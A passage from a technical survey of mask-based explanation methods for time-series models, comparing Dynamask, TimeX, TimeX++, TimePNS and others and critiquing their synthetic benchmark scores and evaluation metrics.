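3. Plot the error against the area. For classifiers, subtract the unperturbed cross-entropy first.
4. Look for the plateau, where keeping more values hardly lowers the error, and take the smallest area on it. In the five-value example, the plateau starts at 0.2.
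5. Add a curve for random masks of the same areas. If random masks preserve the prediction equally well, the plateau says little about the chosen values. This can easily happen when most patients get the same prediction.
6. Refit at the chosen area from several starting points and compare the selected values.
7. Only then raise the smoothness weight in small steps, and stop before the error leaves the plateau.

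Methods with an L1 or L0 penalty have no area to sweep. The user can instead vary the penalty weight by factors of two or three and plot the error against the fraction of values that each rounded mask keeps. This puts masks from different weights, and even different methods, on the same scale.

If the curve falls steadily without levelling off, the prediction probably draws on many values that each contribute a little. Showing masks for two or three areas is then less misleading than showing a single small one. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest gradually increasing the area to see features appear in order of importance, which works if each mask contains the smaller ones. But each mask is fitted separately, so a value may appear at an area of 0.05 and vanish at 0.1 when the model can use either of two interchangeable values.

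For step 6, a new random seed is enough for ExtrMask and ContraLSP, which start from random network weights. Dynamask starts every mask entry at 0.5, so with a fixed operator a new seed has no effect, and the user has to vary the starting mask instead. A simple measure of agreement between two masks is the number of values both select divided by the number at least one selects. Two masks of 150 values that share 120 score 120/180, or 0.67. Two random masks of that size on a 1,488-value record would share about 15 values and score 0.05.

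Even when the runs agree closely, the mask may be wrong, because they could all share a bias from the operator or the penalty. Low agreement at equal error suggests that the values are interchangeable, and the user should not present any single mask as the explanation. Running the whole procedure once on artificial series of similar length is also worthwhile. On the State task, for instance, the curve should level off near an area of one third if the model has learned the rule that sets the labels.

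## Training one network to produce masks for many series

Trying seven mask areas from three starting points takes 21 separate fits to explain one series, and another 21 for the next series. A mask generator avoids this repetition by using a network that takes a series as input and outputs its mask in one pass. The network is trained only once, on thousands of series.

### What a shared network gains and risks

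*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a mask generator called TimeX and compared its speed with Dynamask's. The comparison used two datasets, PAM (motion-sensor recordings of everyday activities) and Epilepsy (one-second recordings of brain activity).

| Dataset | Test series | Dynamask, all test series | TimeX, training | TimeX, all test series |
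|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 534 | 102 s | 580 s | 1.04 s |
| Epilepsy | 2,300 | 358 s | 247 s | 1.07 s |

Dynamask took about 0.19 seconds per PAM series. Including training time, TimeX is faster than Dynamask only after about 3,100 series on PAM and about 1,600 on Epilepsy. If Dynamask took 16 seconds per series, the lower end of what Crabbé and van der Schaar reported, TimeX would be faster after 37 series on PAM. A hospital that explains every new prediction would soon exceed any of these numbers, but a researcher studying twenty patients would not.

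Speed is a weaker argument against gradient-based methods, which need no training. Liu and colleagues measured 105 seconds for Dynamask, 5 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 seconds for their own TimeX++ generator on the PAM test series.

A shared network can also learn patterns that recur across series. If the same wave shape matters in a thousand recordings, the generator can recognise it in a noisy new one, whereas a mask fitted separately is based on that recording alone. TimeX also learns landmarks, which are typical explanations that summarise groups of similar ones. It starts with 50 and discards any that are the nearest landmark for only a few series. On electrocardiograms, the explanations nearest to one landmark resembled each other and differed from those nearest to another.

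The generator may learn which features usually matter and miss the exceptions. Suppose a model's alarms depend on blood pressure in 95 of 100 patients and on potassium in the other five. A generator that always selects blood pressure preserves 95% of the alarms, so its average loss is low. It could learn the exceptions with enough data, but there are few examples of rare cases, and these are often the ones a doctor most wants explained. Dynamask avoids this problem because its loss covers only the patient being explained.

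An analyst can catch many such failures by applying each generated mask to its series and running the explained model on the result. If the prediction changes, the analyst can fit a separate mask for that series, starting from the generated mask instead of from 0.5. A failure can also affect every series at once. Queen and colleagues report that TimeX's training did not converge for a recurrent network on one artificial dataset.

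### TimeX and its surrogate

TimeX trains a surrogate, a second model that receives only masked series and learns to imitate the explained model. It doesn't run the explained model itself on masked series, because they would be off-distribution inputs.

The model being explained has an encoder, which turns a series into an embedding $z$, and a predictor, which turns $z$ into class probabilities $\hat y$. The surrogate has its own encoder and predictor, which train together with the mask generator. Its encoder starts as a copy of the original encoder and continues training on masked series. For each value in the series, the generator outputs a probability $\pi$ of keeping that value, and these probabilities are the explanation.

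During training, TimeX turns the probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. This step has no useful gradient, so TimeX uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard mask in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth function in the backward pass. Queen and colleagues argue that soft masks can mislead. Suppose a model checks whether A is the largest value in a series, where A is 10 and B is 4. If the mask is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, and the replacement value is 0, the model receives 5 and 3.6. A is still the largest, so the prediction doesn't change, even though B has the higher mask value.

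The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MBC}}+\lambda_{\text{LC}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}+\lambda_E\big(\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda_{\text{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big)$$

The model behavior consistency term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MBC}}$, compares relations between series. For every pair in a batch of $N$ series, it measures how similar their embeddings are in the explained model and in the surrogate (marked $E$), and penalizes the difference:

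$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MBC}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D(z_i,z_j)-D(z^E_i,z^E_j)\big)^2$$

$D$ is the cosine similarity. If two patients have a similarity of 0.9 in the explained model and 0.7 in the surrogate, the pair adds 0.04 to the sum. The surrogate's embeddings can differ from the explained model's as long as the same patients are similar to each other in both.

The label consistency term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$, does the same for predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

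$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(\mathrm{JS}(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)-\mathrm{JS}(\hat y^E_i,\hat y^E_j)\big)^2$$

The other two terms shape the mask. $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the divergence from a prior that keeps each value with probability $r$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the average jump between neighbouring probabilities. Queen and colleagues set $r$ to 0.5 on every dataset except PAM, where they used 0.1. Because a prior of 0.5 doesn't favour small masks, users should read the probabilities as a ranking.

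As printed, the label term compares predictions for pairs of series but never compares the surrogate's prediction for a series with the explained model's prediction for the same series. Suppose the explained model gives two patients alarm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the surrogate gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The divergence within each pair is the same, so the loss is zero even though the surrogate has swapped the classes. Starting from a copy of the encoder makes a complete swap unlikely, but users should still check that the surrogate and the explained model agree on each series.

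Both relational terms contribute to the result. On electrocardiograms, where the known answer is the QRS complex (the sharp spike of each heartbeat), TimeX reached an AUPRC of 0.472 with both terms, 0.370 with the label term alone, and 0.162 with the embedding term alone. But matching the explained model's relations does not guarantee that the surrogate relies on the same inputs. If two measurements carry the same information, the explained model may use one while the surrogate learns to use the other.

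### TimeX++ and the information bottleneck

Liu and colleagues also object that a generator can encode the label in its choice of which values to keep, and a surrogate can learn to decode it. Suppose every value in a series is randomly 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if the tenth value is positive and 0 otherwise. A generator that can predict the label could keep a −1 from anywhere in the series when the label is 1, and a 1 when the label is 0. The kept value would then reveal the label perfectly, even though it may have nothing to do with the tenth value. A surrogate trained on such masks could learn this code, but the explained model could not decode it because it uses only the tenth value.

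The same flaw affects the information bottleneck, the principle behind TimeX++. In its usual form, it looks for a part $X'$ of the series $X$ that minimises

$$I(X;X')-\alpha\,I(X';Y)$$

where $Y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The explanation should reveal little about the series as a whole but a lot about the label, and the coded mask does both. TimeX++ therefore replaces the label part of the formula with a direct test on the explained model. It uses the network described earlier to turn the masked series into a more realistic one, $\tilde X$, and runs the explained model $f$ on the result. Its loss is

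$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_M+\beta\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\mathcal{L}_{dr}\big)$$

| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$ | Divergence between $f(X)$ and $f(\tilde X)$ for the same series |
| $\mathcal{L}_M$ | Divergence of the keep probabilities from the prior $r$, plus jumps over time |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ | Difference between the distributions of generated and original series |
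| $\mathcal{L}_{dr}$ | Squared distance between $\tilde X$ and the series with random draws in the masked positions |

The label term now compares each prediction with the original prediction for the same series, which TimeX did not do. Liu and colleagues describe the explained model as a black box, but training requires passing gradients through it, as with Dynamask.

Their derivation of $\mathcal{L}_M$ has a sign error. They want to penalize the mask's entropy so that its probabilities settle near 0 or 1, but the divergence they substitute contains the entropy with the opposite sign. At $r=0.5$, their setting for most datasets, the divergence for one value is $\log 2$ minus its entropy, so minimizing it pushes the probability toward 0.5. The term can still act as a bottleneck, because its average over all series is an upper bound on how much the mask can reveal about the series.

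Liu and colleagues also trained TimeX++ without the label term. AUPRC fell from 0.891 to 0.225 on the artificial FreqShapes data, but only from 0.660 to 0.621 on electrocardiograms.

This second result is surprising because only the label term of the loss involves the explained model. Without that term, the generator learns nothing about the model, yet it still scored higher than the complete TimeX. The QRS complex is the most prominent feature of a heartbeat, so a network can apparently find it from the data alone. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a mask explains the model. Training a generator without the label term is a useful control on any dataset.

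### TimePNS and its necessity signal

TimeX and TimeX++ both reward masks that preserve the prediction. Zheng and colleagues point out that this does not show that altering the selected values would change the decision. At inference, their counterfactual extension of TimeX++ alters only values inside a mask. On electrocardiograms, it changed the prediction to a chosen class for 85% of series, with masks covering 8% of the values on average. But a change may succeed by adding evidence for the chosen class rather than removing evidence for the original one, so it does not show that the original values were necessary.

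Ma and colleagues train their generator, TimePNS, with an explicit necessity signal. The first of two stages trains a mask generator and a latent causal model in parallel. The mask generator has the usual three penalties, for changing the prediction, departing from a sparse prior and jumping over time. The causal model learns the hidden factors described earlier. Under the model's assumptions, the factors at time $t$ fully determine the measurements at that time, and each factor depends on earlier factors, other factors at the same time and its own random noise.

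The causal model works backwards. For each factor $i$, a network $r_i$ takes the current factors $z_t$ and those of the previous $L$ steps, and recovers the noise:

$$\hat\epsilon_{t,i}=r_i(z_{t-L:t-1},\,z_t)$$

The derivatives of this network indicate which factors influence which others. Training penalizes errors in reconstructing the series, noise that doesn't fit the assumed distribution, and dense connections between factors.

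The second stage turns the causal model into a source of supervision:

1. Set one factor $k$ at one time $\tau$ to a reference value.
2. Hold the recovered noise fixed and calculate how the change affects later factors, using a linear approximation.
3. Convert the altered factors back into a series $X^{\text{cf}}$ and run the explained model on it.
4. Record the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class, $\Delta p_{\tau,k}=\max\big(0,\,f_{\hat y}(X)-f_{\hat y}(X^{\text{cf}})\big)$.
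5. Train a gate, a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each factor and time, to follow the pattern of these drops over time while preserving the prediction.
6. Feed the gated factors into the mask generator, which produces the final mask.

For example, suppose that each hour, a factor equals 80% of its value the hour before, plus noise. Lowering it by 1 at hour 5 lowers it by 0.8 at hour 6 and by 0.64 at hour 7. The altered series then recovers gradually instead of dipping only at hour 5.

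TimePNS uses the necessity signal only for series whose first-stage mask already preserves the prediction. This makes sense given Ma and colleagues' definition of necessity, but the series that the generator explains worst get no correction.

### Testing the positions where methods disagree

Two masks often select many of the same obvious positions, which can hide the differences between them. Ma and colleagues therefore took the top 25% of positions from TimePNS and from a rival, either TimeX or TimeX++, and set aside those that both had selected. For each method, they replaced the values at the remaining positions with random draws and measured how much the probability of the true class changed. The two remaining sets always have the same size, so neither method gains by selecting more positions.

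In five of six comparisons on series that the model classified confidently, the positions unique to TimePNS caused the larger change more often. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, TimePNS would come out ahead in at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The test also counts a rise in the true class's probability the same as a fall, although only a fall suggests that the model needed those values.

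On the Epilepsy recording mentioned earlier, removing the half of the time steps that each method selected lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX left out must therefore have been almost enough for the prediction by itself.

TimeX++ closed about two thirds of the gap between TimeX and TimePNS without a necessity signal, so better preservation training may account for much of the improvement on this recording. Ma and colleagues also evaluated TimePNS after each stage, and the second stage improved both sufficiency and necessity on all their real datasets. Training the gate on shuffled necessity scores would show whether this improvement comes from the scores or from the additional network and training.

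### Can the latent model create false necessity?

Errors in the latent model can make an input look necessary when it isn't. If the factor in the earlier example keeps 80% of its value each hour but the latent model has learned 90%, a change of 1 will be 0.35 after ten hours instead of 0.11. The explained model may respond to those later readings, and TimePNS will attribute the response to the hour of the intervention.

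Imperfect reconstruction also adds error, because the necessity score compares the altered series with the original and so includes any confidence lost in reconstruction. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 on the original, 0.80 on the reconstruction without any intervention, and 0.78 after the intervention. The score is 0.17, but the intervention caused only 0.02 of it. The gate's training removes part of this error by subtracting each factor's average score over time, which cancels any loss common to all time steps.

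The effect of reconstruction doesn't cancel out when it destroys a duplicate. In the example of the two thermometers, if the reconstruction lowers one reading from 39 to 37.9 °C, the alarm depends entirely on the other, which then looks necessary. Even a perfect latent model could be misread, because it might represent both thermometers by one hidden temperature. Lowering that temperature would turn off the alarm, so the temperature is necessary even though neither individual reading is.

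Measuring the drop from the reconstruction instead of the original would remove the direct reconstruction error, but not the problem with duplicates. Another safeguard is to replace the selected values in the original series and run the explained model on the result. The disagreement test does this without the latent model, so it provides independent evidence, but only on average across series. A user who wants to call a particular reading necessary should repeat the check for that series.

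The interventions also require a lot of computation. A 178-step recording with eight hidden factors has 1,424 possible interventions, and each requires decoding a series and running the explained model. TimePNS tests only selected time steps and needs the interventions only during training, but Ma and colleagues still list this computation as a limitation.

### Other generators and a different use for masks

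Other recent methods address redundant or fragmented explanations. *Optimal Information Retention for Time-Series Explanations* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORTE, which learns a binary mask meant to contain every important pattern and nothing superfluous. It defines both goals using conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. If two thermometers give identical readings, the second adds no information once the mask includes the first. A mask without redundancy is easier to read, but it can hide that the model could also have used the input left out.

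*TimeSeg* selects whole segments instead of single points, on the grounds that scattered points confuse users. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports a higher AUPRC than TimeX++ on all its real datasets, with statistically significant gains on several, including electrocardiograms. But TimeX++ scored well on electrocardiograms without its label term, so the gain there may be weak evidence of how faithfully either method describes the model.

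Hojjati and Armanfard use a mask generator to train a model instead of explaining one. In ARTA, their anomaly detection method mentioned earlier, the generator outputs one mask value per time step for all sensors. It trains in alternation with the detector on normal data, and the two have opposite aims:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}}=-A(\tilde X)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}=A(X)+\gamma A(\tilde X)$$

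Here $A$ is the anomaly score, $M$ is the mask and $\tilde X$ is the perturbed series. VUS-PR is a measure of detection accuracy that allows for small errors in an anomaly's timing, and higher is better. Averaged over ten datasets, the detector's VUS-PR was 0.40 with this training, 0.29 with a generator that did not adapt to the detector, and 0.23 with no generator.

ARTA's printed formulas don't quite match its stated aim of disturbing only a few time steps. A mask value of 1 keeps the input, as elsewhere, so penalizing $\lVert M\rVert_1$ encourages the generator to replace most of the series. A penalty on $\lVert 1-M\rVert_1$ would keep the disturbance small.

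Hojjati and Armanfard caution that the masks show where the detector is sensitive, not where the anomalies are. Weighting the anomaly score by the mask lowered accuracy on eight of the ten datasets and left it unchanged on one. On the remaining dataset, which records human activities, it raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.69.

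## Scores on synthetic series with known answers

Besides the State task, researchers have tested masks on more than a dozen kinds of artificial series. They know which inputs should matter in each one, so they can compare methods by how well the masks identify those inputs. However, the same method can score very differently from one paper to the next. Some of these differences come from how a score treats the scale of the mask values, and others come from flaws in the tests.

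### Rare features and rare time steps

Two tests by Crabbé and van der Schaar need no trained network. The explained model is a formula, which leaves no doubt about the inputs it uses. Each series has 50 features and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. Every value depends weakly on the three before it and is otherwise random. At relevant time steps the model returns the sum of the squares of the relevant features, and at all other steps it returns 0:

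$$f(X)_t=\mathbf{1}[t\in A_T]\,\sum_{i\in A_X}x_{t,i}^2$$

$A_X$ is the set of relevant features, $A_T$ is the set of relevant time steps, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the rare-feature test, 5 features matter during 25 time steps. In the rare-time test, 25 features matter during 5 consecutive steps. In both tests, 125 values, or 5% of the input, are relevant.

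Dynamask was compared with four simpler methods. Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a fixed value, and permutation swaps it with the same input from another series. Shapley value sampling adds the inputs in random orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Integrated gradients moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline, usually all zeros, to its actual values. It then multiplies each input's change by the output's average gradient with respect to that input along that line. The entries below are AUP/AUR, averaged over ten runs.

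| Method | Rare features | Rare time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99/0.58 | 0.99/0.68 |
| Occlusion | 1.00/0.14 | 1.00/0.14 |
| Permutation | 1.00/0.16 | 1.00/0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99/0.14 | 0.99/0.14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00/0.14 | 1.00/0.14 |

AUP is close to 1 for every method, so it can't separate them. AUR seems to put Dynamask far ahead.

### Why integrated gradients scored 0.14

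As noted earlier, AUR equals the average mask value over the relevant inputs. This holds for any mask, because a relevant input with mask value $m$ counts as found at every threshold $\tau$ up to $m$ and so adds exactly $m$ to the average. Over the set $A$ of relevant inputs, this gives

$$\mathrm{AUR}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{A}\mathbf{1}[m\ge\tau]\,d\tau=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{A}m$$

A method like integrated gradients doesn't produce values between 0 and 1, so its AUR depends on how its scores are rescaled. Crabbé and van der Schaar subtract the lowest score and divide by the highest.

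On the rare tests, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives a relevant input the score

$$x\int_0^1 2\alpha x\,d\alpha=x^2$$

and gives every irrelevant input 0. After rescaling, each relevant input has the value $x^2/\max x^2$, and the AUR is the average square divided by the largest square. Among 125 draws from a normal distribution, the largest square is typically about 7.7 times the average, which predicts an AUR of 1/7.7, or 0.13. The published score is 0.14. The model adds up separate squares, so occlusion with zeros and Shapley value sampling also give each relevant input its square. This would explain why all three methods have the same AUR.

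The low AUR therefore comes from the size of the scores rather than their ranking. Every relevant input scores above every irrelevant one, so the AUPRC is 1. Taking the square root of all the scores would raise the AUR to about 0.29 without changing their order, and setting every positive score to 1 would raise it to 1.

Dynamask's mask values on the relevant inputs are nearly all close to 0 or 1, with an entropy of 0.7 in the rare-feature test against 11 for the simpler methods. Its AUR of 0.58 therefore means that it dropped about 40% of the relevant values, probably those whose squares hardly change when the operator blurs them. Integrated gradients gave all of them a positive score. Dynamask's map is easier to read on this test but less complete.

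Crabbé and van der Schaar report AUPRC for the State task but not for the rare tests. On the State task, Dynamask reached 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.79. That gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the 0.32 gap in AUP, where Dynamask scored 0.88 and integrated gradients 0.56. AUP and AUR nevertheless remain in use. *CoLaX*, from November 2026, defines them the same way and reports them alongside AUPRC.

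### An area search that stops at the answer

The test setup also helped determine how many values Dynamask selected. For the rare tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar tried 50 areas from 0.001 to 0.05 and kept the mask with the lowest error. The largest area, 0.05, is exactly the share of inputs that matter. They justify stopping there by showing that the error levels off as the area approaches 0.05.

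A user could find that plateau on a plot, but the rule of taking the lowest error doesn't locate its start. If the list had continued to 0.1, the rule could have picked a mask of 250 values. At most 125 of them can be relevant, so precision would have been 0.5 or less instead of 0.99. On the State task, the areas ran from 0.15 to 0.35, and the true share of one third is again near the top.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* handles this more openly. In its test with planted answers, it gives Dynamask and ExtremalMask the true sparsity and labels the setting an "oracle sparsity budget", so readers can tell that both methods would probably do worse on data where the true sparsity is unknown.

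### Two groups of series

Liu and colleagues, who developed ContraLSP, repeated the rare-time test and added a version with two groups of 50 series. The relevant time steps and features differ between the groups, and so does the formula. One group keeps the sum of squares. In the other, the model returns the square of the sum, so the effect of each value depends on the others. These are the AUR scores:

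| Method | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Dynamask | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ExtrMask | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ContraLSP | 0.97 | 0.94 |

AUP was again 0.99 or 1.00 for every method. ContraLSP reached an AUR of 1.00 on the rare-feature test with one group. These scores are useful for comparing mask methods because all of them produce values from 0 to 1 directly. ContraLSP keeps nearly all the relevant values, while Dynamask leaves out a third to a half.

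Liu and colleagues use the two-group test to argue that a mask method must account for differences between series. But those differences can't easily explain Dynamask's drop from 0.67 to 0.51, because Dynamask fits each series separately. A second group could affect it only through shared settings, such as using the same mask area for every series.

The new formula is a more likely cause. Suppose the relevant values at one step are 1, −1 and 2. Their sum is 2 and the output is 4. Keeping only the 2 and replacing the others with zero also gives 4. That mask preserves the prediction with the fewest possible values, yet its AUR is one third because all three values are marked as relevant in the answer key. The key includes every input in the formula, but a preservation mask is meant to keep only a small set that is sufficient for the prediction. These sets are the same for a sum of squares but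 can differ when values cancel out.

### The State task in four tables

Dynamask's rare-time score changed only from 0.68 to 0.67 between the two papers, but the published scores on the State task differ much more. The most recent of the four tables compared here is in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents real research problems. Entries are AUP/AUR.

| Source | Dynamask | ExtrMask | ContraLSP | Integrated gradients |
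|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021 | 0.88/0.70 | – | – | 0.56/0.78 |
| Enguehard, 2023 | 0.711/0.763 | 0.885/0.781 | – | 0.918/0.454 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.36/0.79 | 0.87/0.77 | 0.90/0.81 | 0.93/0.34 |
| *ResearchGym*, 2026 | 0.335/0.506 | 0.557/0.012 | 0.495/0.015 | – |

For integrated gradients, the most likely cause is the treatment of signs. An attribution is negative when an input pushes the prediction away from the class in question. If someone subtracts the lowest score and rescales to the range from 0 to 1, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so an input with no effect gets 0.5. This fits Crabbé and van der Schaar's observation that integrated gradients gave 87% of the inputs scores above 0.5, while Dynamask gave only 32% scores that high. They took this as a sign that integrated gradients selects too many inputs. But its AUPRC of 0.79 shows that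 it ranks inputs fairly well, so the rescaling may cause much of the problem.

Later papers seem to have used the absolute values of attributions. In the two-group test, integrated gradients had an AUP of 1.00 even though the square of a sum gives some relevant inputs negative attributions. If the signs had been kept, those inputs would have ranked below the irrelevant ones and lowered the AUP.

The later drop in AUR from 0.454 to 0.34 also looks like a change of scale. Liu and colleagues report AURs between 0.72 and 0.78 times those Enguehard reports, and slightly higher AUPs, for this method and four others: DeepLIFT (another gradient-based method), GradientSHAP, LIME and occlusion. Such similar drops in recall across five different methods are unlikely to be a coincidence. Dividing by a larger maximum, for example one taken over more series, would have this effect.

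Scaling can't explain the differences for Dynamask because its values are already between 0 and 1. Enguehard attributes the change from the 2021 scores to problems in the original code and refers readers to three issue reports in its public repository. Liu and colleagues took their baselines from the original code and from Enguehard's library, and used the supplied settings.

A rough calculation shows what went wrong in the 2024 run. If precision is about the same at every threshold, the mask values add up to roughly the number of relevant inputs times AUR divided by AUP. On the State task this gives:

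| Source | Calculation | Share of the 600 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 200 × 0.70/0.88 = 159 | 27% |
| Enguehard | 200 × 0.763/0.711 = 215 | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 × 0.79/0.36 = 439 | 73% |

Enguehard's Dynamask masks thus kept about the right number of inputs, though more of them were wrong. The 2024 masks kept more than twice as many inputs as the largest area in the original search would allow, so either the program used a different list of areas or the area penalty had little effect. An AUP of 0.36 is barely above the one third that a mask gets for keeping every input, so this score reflects a failed fit and is weak evidence about how well Dynamask can find the right inputs.

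The explained models may also differ. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained their network for 80 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.001, while Liu and colleagues used 50 passes and a rate of 0.0001. Any explanation method can recover less of the labelling rule from a network that has learned less of it.

In the *ResearchGym* table, ExtrMask and ContraLSP have an AUR of about 0.01, so their masks are almost entirely zero. The tuning results showed that both methods collapse this way when the sparsity penalty is too large relative to the penalty on the replacements. Both did well on Switch-Feature in the same table, so the cause is more likely unsuitable settings for the State task than broken code. Dynamask's 0.335/0.506 is what a mask unrelated to the answer would score if its values averaged about 0.5.

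### A fixed mask that matches the best methods

The State task, which *TIMING* (2025) describes as a standard test for explanations of time series, draws each step independently under the published transition probabilities. The next state doesn't depend on the current one, so earlier and later values contain no information about the current label.

Feature 3 sets the label at about 90% of all steps. A fixed mask that keeps only feature 3 at every step, whatever the model and series, has precision and recall of 0.90 at every threshold, so its AUP and AUR are both 0.90. No mask method in the four tables scores higher on either measure, and only ContraLSP equals it on AUP.

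The ranking scores have the same weakness. Ranking feature 3 first, feature 2 second and feature 1 last at every step gives an AUPRC of 0.86 and an AUROC (the probability that a random relevant input ranks above a random irrelevant one) of 0.95. Dynamask reached 0.85 and 0.93. A method can therefore score well on this task even if it has learned only which feature usually matters.

Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted 100 masks on the State task with each of three perturbation operators. Masks fitted with the Gaussian blur or the moving average had an AUROC of 0.90, and those fitted with the past-only average had 0.86. Masks from any two operators agreed on 80% to 85% of the inputs. Two unrelated masks that each keep a third of the inputs would agree on about 56%, so the choice of operator mattered fairly little. But masks that simply favour feature 3 would also agree closely, so the same doubt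 applies to this comparison.

The programs that generate the series may not follow the printed probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe the State task as having time-dependent transitions, yet they print the same matrix, which can't produce them. Anyone who uses the task can check by counting state changes, since the printed matrix implies about 36 in a series of 200 steps. If states last much longer than that rate implies and occur about equally often, the fixed mask loses its advantage.

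### When the answer key does not fit the model

The key for the State task lists the feature that generated the label at each step. The trained network doesn't know the hidden state, though, and has to infer it from the features. The best possible prediction therefore uses several features at once, and it is easy to work out under the printed probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability of state 0 given the current values and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Ignoring the tiny correlations between features, the best prediction is

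$$P(y=1\mid x)=q\,\sigma(x_2)+(1-q)\,\sigma(x_3),\qquad q=\sigma\big(-2.45+0.25x_1+2.5(x_2+x_3)\big)$$

This example uses a time step in state 0 where every feature is at its average for that state. Only feature 2 is marked as relevant in the answer key. The table shows what happens when a perturbation operator replaces feature 2 or feature 3 with its average over the whole dataset.

| Input | Probability of state 0 | Predicted probability of label 1 |
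|---|---|---|
| Original values (0.1, 1.6, 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Feature 2 replaced with −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Feature 3 replaced with −1.3 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Replacing feature 3, which the answer key marks as irrelevant here, changes the prediction more than twice as much as replacing feature 2. A mask that keeps feature 3 therefore describes the model correctly but loses points. At a typical step in state 1, the key is right, because replacing feature 3 moves the prediction from 0.18 to 0.21 and replacing feature 2 changes almost nothing. The key is thus wrong mainly at the rare steps that could distinguish a good mask from the fixed mask.

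Crabbé and van der Schaar recognise that a score depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method, so they also included the rare tests, where the model is a formula. A mask can fail on the State task because the fit is poor or because the network uses inputs other than those in the answer key, and AUP and AUR can't show which is the cause.

### Switch-Feature

Switch-Feature, with its three hidden states, is a better test of whether a mask can follow a change over time. Each series has 100 steps, and a state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.95, so it lasts 20 steps on average. The features follow a Gaussian process, which makes them vary smoothly around averages that depend on the state.

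No single state dominates. In the long run, the most common one accounts for 37.5% of the steps, so a mask that always keeps the same feature would have a precision and recall of less than 0.4. The published AUP/AUR scores also agree much better than on the State task:

| Method | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | *ResearchGym*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.35/0.77 | 0.362/0.754 |
| ExtrMask | 0.97/0.65 | 0.978/0.745 |
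| ContraLSP | 0.98/0.80 | 0.970/0.851 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91/0.44 | – |

Uendes and colleagues measured 0.986/0.748 for ExtrMask, which is close to both columns. Learned replacements therefore have a clear and repeatable advantage over Dynamask here. One reason may be that the features are smooth. A narrow local average barely changes a smooth curve, so Dynamask gets little information about which values matter, as it does on a flat series.

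The comparison between ContraLSP and ExtrMask is less certain. Liu and colleagues chose ContraLSP's penalty weights by comparing AUP and AUR, which require the known answer, across 25 combinations, while the rival methods kept their authors' settings. The known answer also has the same weakness as in the State task, because a network may need other features to infer the hidden state.

### Shapes, trends and quiet stretches

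Queen and colleagues created a different family of tests for TimeX, in which the class depends on a pattern somewhere in the series. *TimeSAE* describes them as follows:

| Dataset | What distinguishes the classes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | The shape of a recurring spike or dip and how often it recurs | The positions of the pattern |
| SeqComb-UV | Two rising or falling stretches of 10 to 20 steps, in a particular order | Both stretches |
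| SeqComb-MV | The same, with the stretches in different, randomly chosen features | The times and features of both stretches |
| LowVar | A stretch of unusually low variance in a noisy series | Its time and feature |

The patterns change position from one series to the next, so a mask that always selects the same place can't do well. In 2026, Ma and colleagues compared their generator, TimePNS, with earlier methods on three of these datasets, using a Transformer as the model being explained. The table combines their AUPRC scores with those from the 2024 TimeX++ paper by Liu and colleagues.

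| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, both papers | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, 2024 only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| TimeX, 2026 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| TimeX++, 2026 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| TimePNS, 2026 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| TimeX++, 2024 | 0.89 | about 0.76 | about 0.95 |

The generators perform much better than Dynamask on all three datasets. Dynamask's scores and standard deviations in the two papers match to four decimal places on every dataset and measure, so the 2026 table almost certainly reprints the older results and doesn't provide independent evidence about Dynamask.

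The 2026 table also leaves out integrated gradients. On LowVar, this method equalled TimeX in 2024 without training a second network, and on FreqShapes it came much closer to the generators than Dynamask did. The generators have a large advantage over it only on SeqComb-MV.

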